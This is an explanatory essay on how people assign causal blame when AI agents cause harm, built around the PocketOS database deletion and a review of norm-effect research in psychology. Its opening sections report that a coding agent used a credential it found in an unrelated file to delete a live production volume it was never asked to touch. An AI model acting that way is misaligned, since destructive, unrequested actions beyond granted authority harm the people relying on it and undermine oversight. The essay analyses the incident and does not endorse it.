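# How people assign causal blame when an AI agent causes harm under human-granted permissions

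## What does it mean to say who caused the harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or making payments. It can do this only because people give it access to their files, accounts and machines. When an agent does damage with that access, several parties have usually contributed: the user, who set the task; the deployer, the organisation that put the agent into service; the developer, the company that built it; and the agent itself. (One company can be user, deployer and developer at once.) People who hear about the damage tend to call only one or two of these the cause. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have long studied how people make that choice, which affects who gets sued, who loses customers and who has a reason to spend money on preventing the next accident.

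### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The fullest account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April.

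The day before, the agent had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage unit that holds a database. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. As far as anyone at PocketOS could see, the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume, were gone too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

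The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway, which also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, did later recover it. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored everything within 30 minutes of his contacting Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). By then about two days had passed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

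Crane had meanwhile asked the agent why it did it. In reply, the agent listed its violations: it had guessed that the deletion would touch only staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation, and had run a destructive command that nobody requested. Crane published this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went on inside the model. Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News pointed out that a language model asked to explain itself writes text that fits the conversation so far, and that this text need not describe what produced the earlier command. Others answered that people also make up reasons for what they did, which is true but doesn't make the agent's reasons any better. This weakness matters little, because the command itself is on record and Crane could compare the rules in the reply with his own project's rules and with Cursor's published ones.

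Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and blamed Railway somewhat more because its flaws were in the architecture and affected every customer. He left the question of Anthropic's share for later. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, responded for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He conceded that the API had lacked an undo function and that the token screen was confusing, but also pointed to the very broad token and the agent's own initiative. Cooper spoke more bluntly of a "rogue customer AI". Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Many onlookers blamed Crane. According to Boran's *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (2026), the most viral response called his post a scathing indictment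 of AI "and also 100% this guy's fault".

### Many conditions, one cause

A natural way to settle such a quarrel is to apply the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test settles very little in the PocketOS case.

| Condition | Who supplied it | Had it been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the delete command | The agent, running on Anthropic's model | No deletion |
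| A working token lay in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent would have had to ask a person for one |
| The token worked for every operation | Railway's design and PocketOS's setup | Railway's API would have refused the command |
| The command ran without a person's approval | Cursor's design and PocketOS's setup | Crane could have said no |
| The API deleted the volume at once | Railway | Crane could have undone the deletion |
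| No recent copy existed outside Railway | PocketOS | A much shorter outage |

Every row passes. (So do conditions that nobody would bother to mention, such as PocketOS having an internet connection that afternoon.)

The test's answer depends on which harm one asks about. The last row concerns the outage and the lost bookings, and has no bearing on whether the volume disappeared. The answer also depends on what one imagines in place of the thing removed. Crane complained that Railway's API had not asked for confirmation. A commenter on Hacker News replied that an agent in that state would have answered "Yes". If that is right, a confirmation prompt would not have saved the volume, but a step that only a human could complete would have. Crane's list of demands does ask for such a step.

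But however carefully the table is made, it will have more than one row. When people say "the cause was the token" or "the cause was the AI", they are doing what philosophers and psychologists call causal selection: picking one or a few of the many conditions an outcome needed and calling those the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is an example. The entry names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and it lists Railway's API among the systems involved. The field for the entity presented as the main cause, which software filled in, reads "AI". An engineer's commentary, O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database*, covers the same facts and concludes that AI was an amplifier of existing weaknesses "rather than the cause itself". The two accounts don't conflict about what happened in those nine seconds, but they select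 different causes.

Users sometimes blame themselves. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website and lost a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the tool unable to tell the live system from duplicates. Crane's case was similar in that it involved a coding agent, a live database, a flawed setup and an eventual recovery with the cloud provider's help. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Similar cases have followed, and in September *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

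Part of the trouble is that "who caused this?" can stand for any of four questions:

- What made a difference? This is the but-for question, and it is about facts, including facts about what would have happened.
- What do people call the cause? This is causal selection, and one answers it by observing people.
- Who is to blame? Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault. It turns on what they did, what they owed to others, and foreseeability, meaning how far they could have expected the harm.
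- Who must pay? This is legal liability, and it depends on contracts and statutes as well as on fault.

The questions of who caused a harm, who is to blame and what would prevent it often have different answers. One Hacker News commenter argued that you can't blame an AI for misbehaving any more than you can blame a tractor for ploughing up a groundhog's burrow. The commenter was denying that the tractor is to blame, not that it ploughed up the burrow. Another commenter thought the loss was far more Crane's fault than Railway's, but still recommended that providers delay every deletion by a few hours, since this would help even when the user is entirely at fault. Crane later took part in what ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* calls a "blameless postmortem", in which engineers look for everything that made a difference without assigning fault.

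Blame can differ greatly from what the table shows because it also depends on what each party could have foreseen, which does not change what made a difference on 24 April. Crane wrote that he had no idea the token could delete anything. If we accept this, he is less to blame, though Railway's documentation did state that the command was permanent, which makes him more to blame. Railway also had a warning, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window covered deletions from the dashboard but not those made through the API.

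The agent cannot pay for the harm because it owns nothing. Crane said within days that he had contacted lawyers. A rental business that lost a Saturday's income might well seek compensation from PocketOS, the company it pays, whatever it thinks of Cursor.

### What the agent could do and what it was allowed to do

In Railway's statement, Abdelwahab wrote that the request "was authenticated, and our API honored it", and later that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Both remarks are correct, though they seem to conflict. The first is about granted access, which is what an agent is technically able to do with the passwords, tokens and settings it has. The second is about authority, which is what the person who gave the access meant to allow, and is often narrower. The agent stayed within its access because the token could delete volumes, but it exceeded its authority because PocketOS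 had made the token for web domains and had set the agent to work on staging.

"Granted" is slightly too strong a word here, because nobody gave the agent that token directly. The token was in a file the agent could open, and Crane did not know how much access it provided. The agent therefore had more access than he believed he had given it, and more than he wanted it to have.

Authority can be hard to pin down too. Crane never asked for a deletion. Still, someone who sends an agent to fix things in a test environment may well be content for it to break a few things there, and according to its own reply the agent took the volume for a staging one. On the other hand, Crane said in a further post, which a commenter quoted on Hacker News, that the session was in Cursor's plan mode. Cursor markets that mode as read-only until a person approves. If the session really was in plan mode, the agent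 had authority to change nothing whatever. (A commenter doubted the claim; others said they had seen agents edit files in such modes.)

Much of the disagreement over Crane is about which of the two notions a person has in mind. One of his critics, who thought the access settled the matter, asked, "You just gave an AI destructive write access to your production environment?" Crane's case rests on authority, because he had told the agent not to do this sort of thing and it did.

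### The rules each side pointed to

Almost everyone who named a culprit also named a rule that the culprit had broken. A norm violation here means breaking a moral, legal or workplace rule, or failing to work as designed. The PocketOS case has many possible norm violations.

In its reply, the agent cited an instruction that forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume through Railway's API is not a git command. The deletion fell outside the rule's literal wording but plainly within its purpose, and the agent interpreted the rule that way in its reply. Cursor's documentation also described guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but none stopped this one. Some commenters thought Crane was naive to believe in the guardrails, while others asked what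 else a customer can do but trust what vendors say about their products.

Good practice for tokens includes least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. O'Reilly compares this to a hotel key, which would let a thief into only one room. The same commentary adds that credentials should expire, so that an old one left on a disk is useless to whoever finds it. It is unclear whether PocketOS broke the rule of least privilege or Railway made it impossible to follow. Crane said that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab said that they could be limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available because the setup screen made that the easiest choice. Both may be partly right. Crane thought he had a token that could only change domains. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where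 a token works, but apart from a separate login scheme for third-party apps, nothing on the list limits a token to one kind of operation.

The usual standard for backups is the 3-2-1 rule: three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept elsewhere. Critics repeatedly cited this rule to Crane, who had relied on the provider's backups. Those were stored alongside the original data, and Crane said it was misleading of Railway to call them "backups".

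The duty to design a safe interface is the most contested of these duties. Crane thought it indefensible that one command could wipe a live database without a confirmation. The O'Reilly commentary calls this a misunderstanding, because APIs exist for automation and customers who want a human check must build it. That seems right about confirmations, but it doesn't clear Railway of blame, because Railway could have delayed deletions without requiring a human check. Its dashboard already delayed them by 48 hours. The company has since applied the same delay to the API, which Abdelwahab described as bringing the API up to Railway's existing standard.

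### Judging invented stories

Experiments find that people rate a norm-violating contributor as more causal than an equally necessary one that broke no norm. Broken rules may also explain whom people blamed in the PocketOS argument, but we can't establish that from the argument alone. People chose whether to comment, they had read different accounts, and the features of the case all occurred together, so we can't separate their effects. Someone who blamed Crane may have done so because of the token, the backups or the tone of his post.

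Researchers therefore mostly use vignette experiments, in which each participant reads a short invented story and then rates, for instance, how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that the user caused the loss. The researchers write two or more versions that differ in one detail and assign participants to them at random. For example, the company in a PocketOS-like story might forbid the agent to delete anything in one version and give no such instruction in the other. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the instruction caused the difference. By asking separately about cause, blame and payment, researchers can also test whether a detail changes one judgment but not the others.

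The main weakness of a vignette is that it is so unlike a real incident. The participant reads a paragraph, has nothing at stake, and must accept the facts as given, including any statement that the founder did not know what the token could do. Crane's readers could dispute the facts, and much of their argument was about whether he should have known. The apparent harm also changed while they were judging it. On the Saturday the data looked lost for good, but a couple of days later PocketOS had it back.

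## Why do people name the rule-breaker as the cause?

The receptionist of a philosophy department keeps a supply of pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them. Professors must buy their own, but they take the pens anyway, despite her repeated email reminders. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

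Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this story in 2008 and found that people agreed far more that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had. The two took the same number of pens, and in the story both professors and assistants regularly take them, so neither the but-for test nor frequency distinguishes the two. They differ because the professor broke a ban on taking pens. This preference for naming the norm-violator is called the norm effect, and the pen story is its best-known example.

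Later versions of the story also suggest that breaking a rule makes someone seem more like the cause. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) let the professors take pens too, and people became less inclined to call Smith the cause. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) kept the ban but had professors always take pens and assistants never, so the assistant was the one acting unusually. People still tended to name the professor. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, review both studies, along with one in which people who disagreed about abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about how much those who performed them had caused what followed. Some of the early evidence was thin, though, and Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, pointed out that one of the first two pen studies had only 18 participants.

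### A rule about answering the phone

Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, recruited about 2,000 people and used a story closer to software. Alice and Zoe work for the same company and sometimes log in to its central computer. Nobody knows that whenever two people are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. One day both log in at nine, and the computer sends the email. Asked who caused this, participants could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure. Of the 81 who read this version, 81.5% chose "both".

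Another group read the same story with a company policy added. Under the policy, only Alice may log in during the morning and only Zoe during the afternoon, so that someone is always free to answer the phone. This time, 74 of 92 people (80.4%) named Zoe alone, and only 12% named both.

The policy has nothing to do with emails. Zoe's login contributed exactly what Alice's did, and she would have broken the policy even if no email had gone out. So breaking a rule can change whom people call the cause of an outcome, even if the rule isn't meant to prevent that outcome. If this carries over to AI incidents, a company that was breaching an unrelated policy that day could look more like the cause than it otherwise would. Reuter and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that participants may have assumed Zoe had never logged in on a morning before. In that case, her login and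 the email were both happening for the first time, which is a fair reason to connect them.

The order of the logins also affected whom people named. When neither woman broke a rule and one logged in half an hour after the other, 43.9% named only the later one and 39.5% named both. When Zoe broke the policy but logged in before Alice, 62.7% still named only Zoe. An AI agent's destructive command normally comes after a person grants it access, so order alone should make the agent look more like the cause, but an earlier rule violation can outweigh the effect of order.

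In some versions, the double login deleted emails with important customer information. When nobody had broken a rule, 43.2% of participants said that neither woman caused the loss, compared with 11.1% when the result was a harmless empty email. People seem reluctant to call someone the cause of a harm they could not have foreseen. But when Zoe had broken the policy, most participants named her as the cause, whether the result was good, bad or neutral.

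### How one person's violation affects the other's rating

In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and was hurt. The court held that the seller was not the cause, because the women had been negligent. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) takes its title from this pattern, in which one contributor's norm violation makes the others seem less causal.

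In the first test, 60 people read a story about a pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique shop. Bill gets the right one from a friend, either by buying it or by stealing it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sue had caused the two of them to own the pair, and how much they agreed that Bill had. When Bill stole his bookend instead of buying it, his average rating rose from 4.80 to 5.97. Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37, although she did the same thing in both versions.

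A second experiment, with 120 people, used the computer story from Reuter and colleagues but renamed the characters Billy and Suzy. When Billy broke the login policy, Suzy's average rating fell from 4.12 to 2.13. Her rating also fell, from 4.27 to 2.90, when the double login had a useful result, deleting emails that contained viruses. A wish to clear Suzy of blame would not explain this second drop, because people don't blame someone for a good outcome.

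*An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence that people do not divide a fixed amount of causation, with one party losing whatever another gains. In the study, 1,000 people each read one of five stories, including the ones about the pens and the computer. The study varied independently whether each of the two characters broke a rule. Both earlier effects appeared again. Breaking a rule raised a character's own rating by 2.30 points if the other character had followed the rules and by 2.75 if the other had also broken one. The other character's violation lowered the rating by 0.88 points for someone who had followed the rules, but by only 0.43 for someone who had also broken one.

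These numbers don't fit a fixed total of causal blame shared between Suzy and Billy. If the total were fixed, Billy would lose more whenever Suzy gained more. But Suzy gains more from breaking a rule when Billy has already broken one, and Billy loses less in that case. The figures also imply that each character scored 1.87 points higher when both broke a rule than when neither did. So a company that shows its customer was also careless shouldn't expect its own rating to fall much.

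### Forbidden, unlikely and faulty

The abnormal events discussed so far have been forbidden acts. An event can also be abnormal because it is rare or because a part malfunctions. An agent's deletion of a live database might well be forbidden, rare and a malfunction, so it helps to know whether each kind of abnormality affects causal judgments separately.

Unlikely events can also affect causal judgments, at least where chance is involved. Kominsky and colleagues described a man who wins a board game only if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice beats a certain number. He gets heads and rolls a twelve. When the dice only had to beat two, people largely agreed that he won because of the coin flip (5.19). When they had to beat eleven, agreement fell to 2.88, though nobody did anything wrong in either version. Icard and colleagues found that people also rated an event as more of a cause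 when it was itself improbable (5.58) than when it was expected (4.58), across four stories. In their parallel experiment, a forbidden act scored 5.61 and a permitted one 3.37. That gap is more than twice as wide, but the comparison is rough because the stories differed.

The results for unusual behaviour by people conflict. Sytsma and colleagues separated what is unusual for a group from what is unusual for one person. They reran the pen story with 151 people and varied whether assistants and professors in general tended to take pens. This made no significant difference, even when they removed the ban. An individual's habits did make a clear difference, but in the opposite direction from the dice. People rated a habitual pen-taker as *more* of a cause than someone who rarely took pens. In one version, they rated an assistant who always took pens, with permission, as more of a cause than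 a professor who hardly ever took them and did so without permission. A habitual taker might have taken several pens by the time the receptionist needed one, but the pattern held when the researchers rewrote the story to rule this out. They think that in such cases "cause" means something close to "responsible", and that a reckless habit makes a person more responsible.

In other experiments, people instead rated the person who acted out of character as the greater cause. Kirfel and Lagnado (2019), in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, argue that how often someone does something matters because it changes what that person knows. This might explain the conflicting results, since stories about habits often leave readers to guess who knew what.

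People also name faulty parts as causes, though the effect seems weaker. In a second experiment by Gill and colleagues, a machine buzzes only if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery together. People agreed more that it buzzed because of the red wire if the red wire was not meant to touch the battery. The increase, averaged over this story and another about an alien's organs, was 0.98 points when the other part worked properly, compared with 2.30 for human rule-breaking. The analysis included 3,000 participants and excluded another 2,060, mostly for failed attention checks or shared internet addresses. A wire has no intentions and deserves no blame, yet people treated its misplacement somewhat as they treated Professor Smith taking the pen.

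In all of these experiments, people judge a case they have just read about. *Demoralizing causation* objects that the strong claims about morality and causation rest on this one narrow kind of data, and describes other kinds of causal thinking that moral considerations do not seem to affect.

### Imagining what should have happened

Icard and colleagues think a ban on taking pens affects judgments about what caused a shortage because, when something abnormal happens, people readily imagine the normal thing happening instead. So people wonder what would have happened if Smith had left the pens alone, but seldom wonder the same about the assistant. *Cause and Burn* describes some support for this from the study by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in which people's judgments about whether things would have gone differently without Smith's act partly explained how much they considered him the cause.

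Their model works as follows. Someone who is judging a possible cause, C, imagines a few versions of the event. How often C occurs in those versions depends on how normal it is, where "normal" blends what usually happens with what ought to happen. If C is absent from a version, the person checks whether C was necessary: with everything else as it actually was, does the outcome go away? (This is the but-for test.) If C is present, the person checks whether C was sufficient: does the outcome still follow when other circumstances are free to vary? The causal strength of C is the share of these checks that it passes in the long run:

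**causal strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency**

P(C present) is the chance that the person imagines C happening, and P(C absent) is one minus that.

Suppose a harm requires both a grant of access and a destructive act. If either is missing, the harm doesn't happen, so each has a necessity of 1. Each is sufficient only if the other is also present, so the sufficiency of each equals the normality of the other. Suppose also that giving an agent this kind of access is quite normal (0.9), and that deleting a live database without being asked is not (0.1).

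Suppose someone judging the agent imagines the event 100 times. In 90 versions the agent leaves the database alone, and the harm disappears. In the other 10 it deletes the database, and the harm occurs in the nine where the person has granted access. The agent's act therefore passes 99 checks out of 100 and scores 0.99. For the person who granted access, the harm disappears in the 10 versions where they withhold it. They grant it in the other 90, but the agent deletes the database in only nine of those, so the person's act passes 19 checks and scores 0.19.

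If the grant was abnormal too, perhaps because company policy forbids giving agents live credentials, its normality might also be 0.1. Each party then scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The formula also covers cases in which the agent does something perfectly ordinary:

| Grant of access | Agent's act | Agent's score | Grantor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (0.9) | Abnormal (0.1) | 0.99 | 0.19 |
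| Abnormal (0.1) | Abnormal (0.1) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Abnormal (0.1) | Normal (0.9) | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Normal (0.9) | Normal (0.9) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The values 0.9 and 0.1 are made up, but for any values, the agent's score minus the grantor's equals the normality of the grant minus the normality of the act (here 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.9 − 0.1). So on this model, people who disagree about whether the grant or the act was the bigger cause are disagreeing about which was more abnormal. That fits the PocketOS argument rather well, since nearly everyone who named a culprit also named a broken rule.

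The table shows the asymmetry that Gill and colleagues found. The grantor's misconduct lowers the agent's score by only 0.08 when the agent behaves abnormally (first row to second), but by 0.72 when the agent behaves normally (last row to third). Researchers noticed only after the model was built that its formula implies this asymmetry, and Gill and colleagues then tested for it. The contrast in their data is much milder than in the table (drops of 0.43 and 0.88 points), so the values 0.9 and 0.1 probably exaggerate how differently people treat normal and abnormal acts.

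The model's equal scores in the second and fourth rows are close to the results for faulty machine parts, where, by their figures, two misplaced parts scored only 0.06 points higher than two correct ones. For people, the difference was the 1.87 points mentioned above. The model can allow for some difference, because two permitted acts score 0.79 each if their normality is 0.7. But when the contributors are human, something besides imagined alternatives, such as blame, may also affect the ratings.

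Gill and colleagues compared their formula with two others, the SAMPLE model and the counterfactual effect size model. Both also predict that people judge a rule-breaker to be more of a cause and the other party less of one. They predict the asymmetry only under special assumptions, but the effect size model has fitted a separate set of finely graded ratings better than its competitors. The general idea that people weigh some alternatives more heavily than others looks safer than any one formula. Icard and colleagues stress that they did not test whether people actually sample imagined cases.

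The worked example also simplifies a chain into a joint condition. It treats the grant and the act as independent events that are both needed for the harm. But the grant comes first and makes the act possible, and a broad token left in a readable file may make a bad act more likely. Icard and colleagues tested only the arrangement with independent events and left others for later work. Reuter and colleagues mention earlier research by McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) on chains in which one event creates the opportunity for another. People picked the later event when both were physical, but picked both events when both were human actions. An AI agent's command doesn't clearly fit either category.

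Safeguards complicate causal judgments further. Suppose Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way. The spill needed both Mike and Peter, yet most people would call Mike more of a cause. The two-switch formula would distinguish them only by how normal their acts were. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* uses this example and finds that norms affect judgments in such cases too. Someone who switches off an approval prompt is in Peter's position, because they removed a safeguard that would have stopped the harm.

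### When either one would have been enough

Suppose two agents, one authorised and one not, send the same delete command at the same moment, and either command alone would wipe the database. Sufficiency is then 1 for both agents, and necessity is 0 because removing one command would not prevent the harm. The formula reduces to P(C present), or how normal the act was, so the authorised agent scores 0.9 and the unauthorised one 0.1.

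So the norm effect should reverse, and the rule-breaker should seem *less* of a cause, because people readily imagine the case without the unauthorised command and see that the database would still be gone.

Icard and colleagues tested the prediction in two experiments and recruited 480 people for each. In one story, an office motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy arrive at nine. Sometimes the detector needs two people to set it off and sometimes one is enough, and sometimes Billy has permission to be there and sometimes not. Other stories involved a bridge collapse, information deleted from a network and a car that needed starting. The second experiment replaced forbidden acts with improbable events. These are the average ratings for the contributor whose normality varied:

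| | Both contributions needed | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Permitted act | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Improbable event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Expected event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The effect reversed for both forbidden acts and improbable events. The reversal is smaller than the ordinary effect, particularly for forbidden acts, but it is hard to explain if people simply call the person they disapprove of the cause, because Billy behaves no better when the detector needs only one person. Icard and colleagues allow that disapproval may partly explain judgments in other cases. When both acts were necessary, the norm effect was weakest in the story about starting the car, the only one that ended well, and they suggest that people may dislike giving a wrongdoer credit for a good result.

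Superseding also stops when either person's contribution is enough to cause the outcome. In an earlier experiment with the motion detector, Kominsky and colleagues asked 240 people about Suzy, who was always meant to be there. With the two-person detector, her causal rating fell from 4.11 to 2.46 when Billy broke the rule. With the one-person detector, it barely changed (4.62 and 4.53), and a version with the coin and the dice gave the same pattern. Suzy's arrival would have set off the one-person detector whatever Billy did, so imagining him at home doesn't weaken her arrival as a cause.

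The ordinary effect applies to most incidents like the PocketOS deletion, because an agent cannot misuse access it does not have. The reversal would apply to redundant failures, such as two faulty programs that each wipe the same disk.

### People who did not know

Crane's claim that he did not know what the token could do is relevant to blame, but ignorance also seems to affect whether people call someone the cause. Samland and Waldmann (2016) found that people rated a person who unknowingly broke a norm as no more of a cause than someone who followed it.

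Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, reran 12 studies, published between 2003 and 2019, in which norm violations had changed judgments about causation, freedom, happiness and other matters that are not obviously moral. In two large experiments, they added versions in which the person did the same thing but did not know that it violated a norm. Across these judgments, the violation's influence depended largely on whether the person knew about it. Participants were also less likely to consider what an ignorant person could have done differently.

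That last result fits the idea that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, if what counts as abnormal depends partly on what the person knew. It fits the opposing view equally well, because ignorance is also an excuse, so the result can't show whether the norm effect is a bias.

Something similar holds for acts that are merely unusual. In *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021), Kirfel and Lagnado studied cases where two people jointly cause an outcome and one of them rarely acts that way. People saw that person as more of a cause only if the person knew what the act would lead to. Kirfel and Lagnado suggest that people imagine different states of knowledge as well as different actions. People asked about a founder who left a powerful token in a file might think "if only he had known what it could do" before they think "if only he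 hadn't left it there".

If the findings carry over to real incidents, readers who believed Crane would have seen him as less of a cause, as well as less at fault. Railway had already received a warning, so it could not claim ignorance as easily.

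## Is the effect of norms on causal judgment a bias?

Psychologists and philosophers mostly agree that the norm effect exists, but they disagree about what produces it and therefore about whether it is a mistake. Someone might call Professor Smith the cause of the pen shortage because they are annoyed with him, in which case annoyance has distorted a factual judgment. But they might also say it because stopping professors from taking pens is the sensible remedy, or because they only mean that Smith is responsible. In those cases, it is hard to see what mistake they have made.

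### Four explanations

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask why people single out causes at all, since someone who knows every but-for fact about an incident can already work out what any change would have done. They think that calling one condition the cause suggests what to change. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she wouldn't have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she will learn more from thinking about how much she drank the night before. Hitchcock and Knobe explain the norm effect by people's tendency to imagine something normal in place of whatever was abnormal. Icard and colleagues later gave much the same explanation in their mathematical model.

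It usually makes sense to change whatever was abnormal, for reasons that depend on the kind of norm. Suppose a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer cannot stand the word "and". Either a different reviewer or deleting every "and" would have saved the paper, but only a different reviewer is likely to help the next one. When someone has done wrong, correcting them is fairer than inconveniencing someone who hasn't, so it seems odd to save the pens by stopping the assistant, who broke no rule, from taking any. When a system has a design, restoring that design is less likely to disrupt something else. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a factory in which oiling the machines is Lauren's job and not Jane's. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have prevented this, but only by leaving her own work to check on Lauren's. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's agreement that Lauren caused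 the breakdown averaged 3.34, compared with 0.37 for Jane.

Hitchcock and Knobe say the habit is worth having because it generally points towards good remedies. They don't say that people consciously look for the best remedy or always find it.

Mark Alicke's culpable control model starts from blame instead. Alicke thinks people often want to blame someone who makes a bad impression, and without realising it they exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Ideally, they would work out what the person did and knew before deciding how much to blame them. In his 1992 experiment, described in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025), a driver collides with another car while speeding home to hide something from his parents, either their anniversary present or a vial of cocaine. People rated the driver as more of a cause when he was hiding cocaine, although the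 cocaine had no part in the crash.

Justin Sytsma and his colleagues think that the everyday word "cause" means something close to "responsible". If so, people who call the norm-violator the cause are using the word correctly. Not every influence on their judgment is legitimate, though. What a person knew, wanted or could do bears on responsibility, but race, gender and general character do not, unless they are evidence of something that does. Sytsma reran the speeding-driver study and found that participants also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which is relevant to a car crash.

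Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) think the effect arises because the question is ambiguous. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can mean "Did Mark's act contribute to it?" or "Should Mark be held accountable for it?" When Mark has broken a norm, people tend to interpret the question the second way. The violation doesn't change their understanding of what led to what. Sytsma's explanation is similar, but he thinks "cause" has a single meaning that includes responsibility, whereas Samland and Waldmann think it has two meanings and that people choose between them.

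The pen story can't decide between these explanations, because all four predict that people will name Smith. They differ over rules that have nothing to do with the harm, and over objects that break down:

| Explanation | Someone breaks a rule unrelated to the harm | An object malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| People imagine normal alternatives | No effect, because obeying the rule would have changed nothing | The object seems more of a cause |
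| The wish to blame distorts the judgment | The rule-breaker seems more of a cause if people disapprove | No effect, unless people want to blame objects |
| "Cause" means roughly "responsible" | No effect | An effect only if people hold objects responsible |
| People hear a question about accountability | The rule-breaker may seem more of a cause | No effect |

### Rules with no point

Güver and Kneer tested the first kind of case in five experiments with 2,688 participants. In the opening story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette sets it alight, and several people are injured. One version includes no rule about smoking. In another, the festival bans it. In a third, the festival bans going topless, and Mark has come in his underwear. In the fourth, the organisers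 have asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record. Mark agrees but then changes his mind, and the attempt fails.

In a second story, Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his apartment building. Sparks from nearby construction work set them on fire, and the building burns. The relevant rule forbids storing things near entrances. The irrelevant rule requires blue bags, and Mark's are grey. The silly rule requires tenants to tie their bags with a special sailor's knot.

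Some participants read a single version of a story. Others read two versions side by side, one with no rule and one in which the man broke a rule, and judged both. The table shows how much more participants saw the man as a cause when he broke each kind of rule than when there was no rule. The differences are in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Rule broken | Festival, one version read | Festival, side by side | Rubbish bags, one version read | Rubbish bags, side by side |
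|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

People who read only one version counted the bare chest, the missing cap and the wrong knot against Mark when they judged what he had caused. Among those who could compare two versions, at least 70% gave identical causal ratings whether or not the man had broken an irrelevant or silly rule. This is good evidence of bias because it relies on the participants' own standard. Once they can see that the cap is the only difference between two cases, most of them agree that it doesn't affect who caused the injuries.

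Sytsma's explanation could still hold if breaking a rule, even a silly one, led people to think that Mark should have seen the danger coming. Güver and Kneer tested this with the rubbish bag story and a new one, in which Mark fires at an outdoor shooting range and a hiker, startled by a boar, tumbles downhill into the path of the bullet. They asked some participants how foreseeable an accident was before telling them it had happened, and asked others afterwards. Those who already knew about the accident rated it as more foreseeable if Mark had broken an irrelevant or silly rule. The ratings of those asked beforehand didn't differ significantly. But when they then learned of the accident, they too rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, by between 0.57 and 0.81 standard deviations. So foreseeability can't account for the effect. In the earlier experiments, participants' beliefs about what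 Mark knew or wanted couldn't account for it either.

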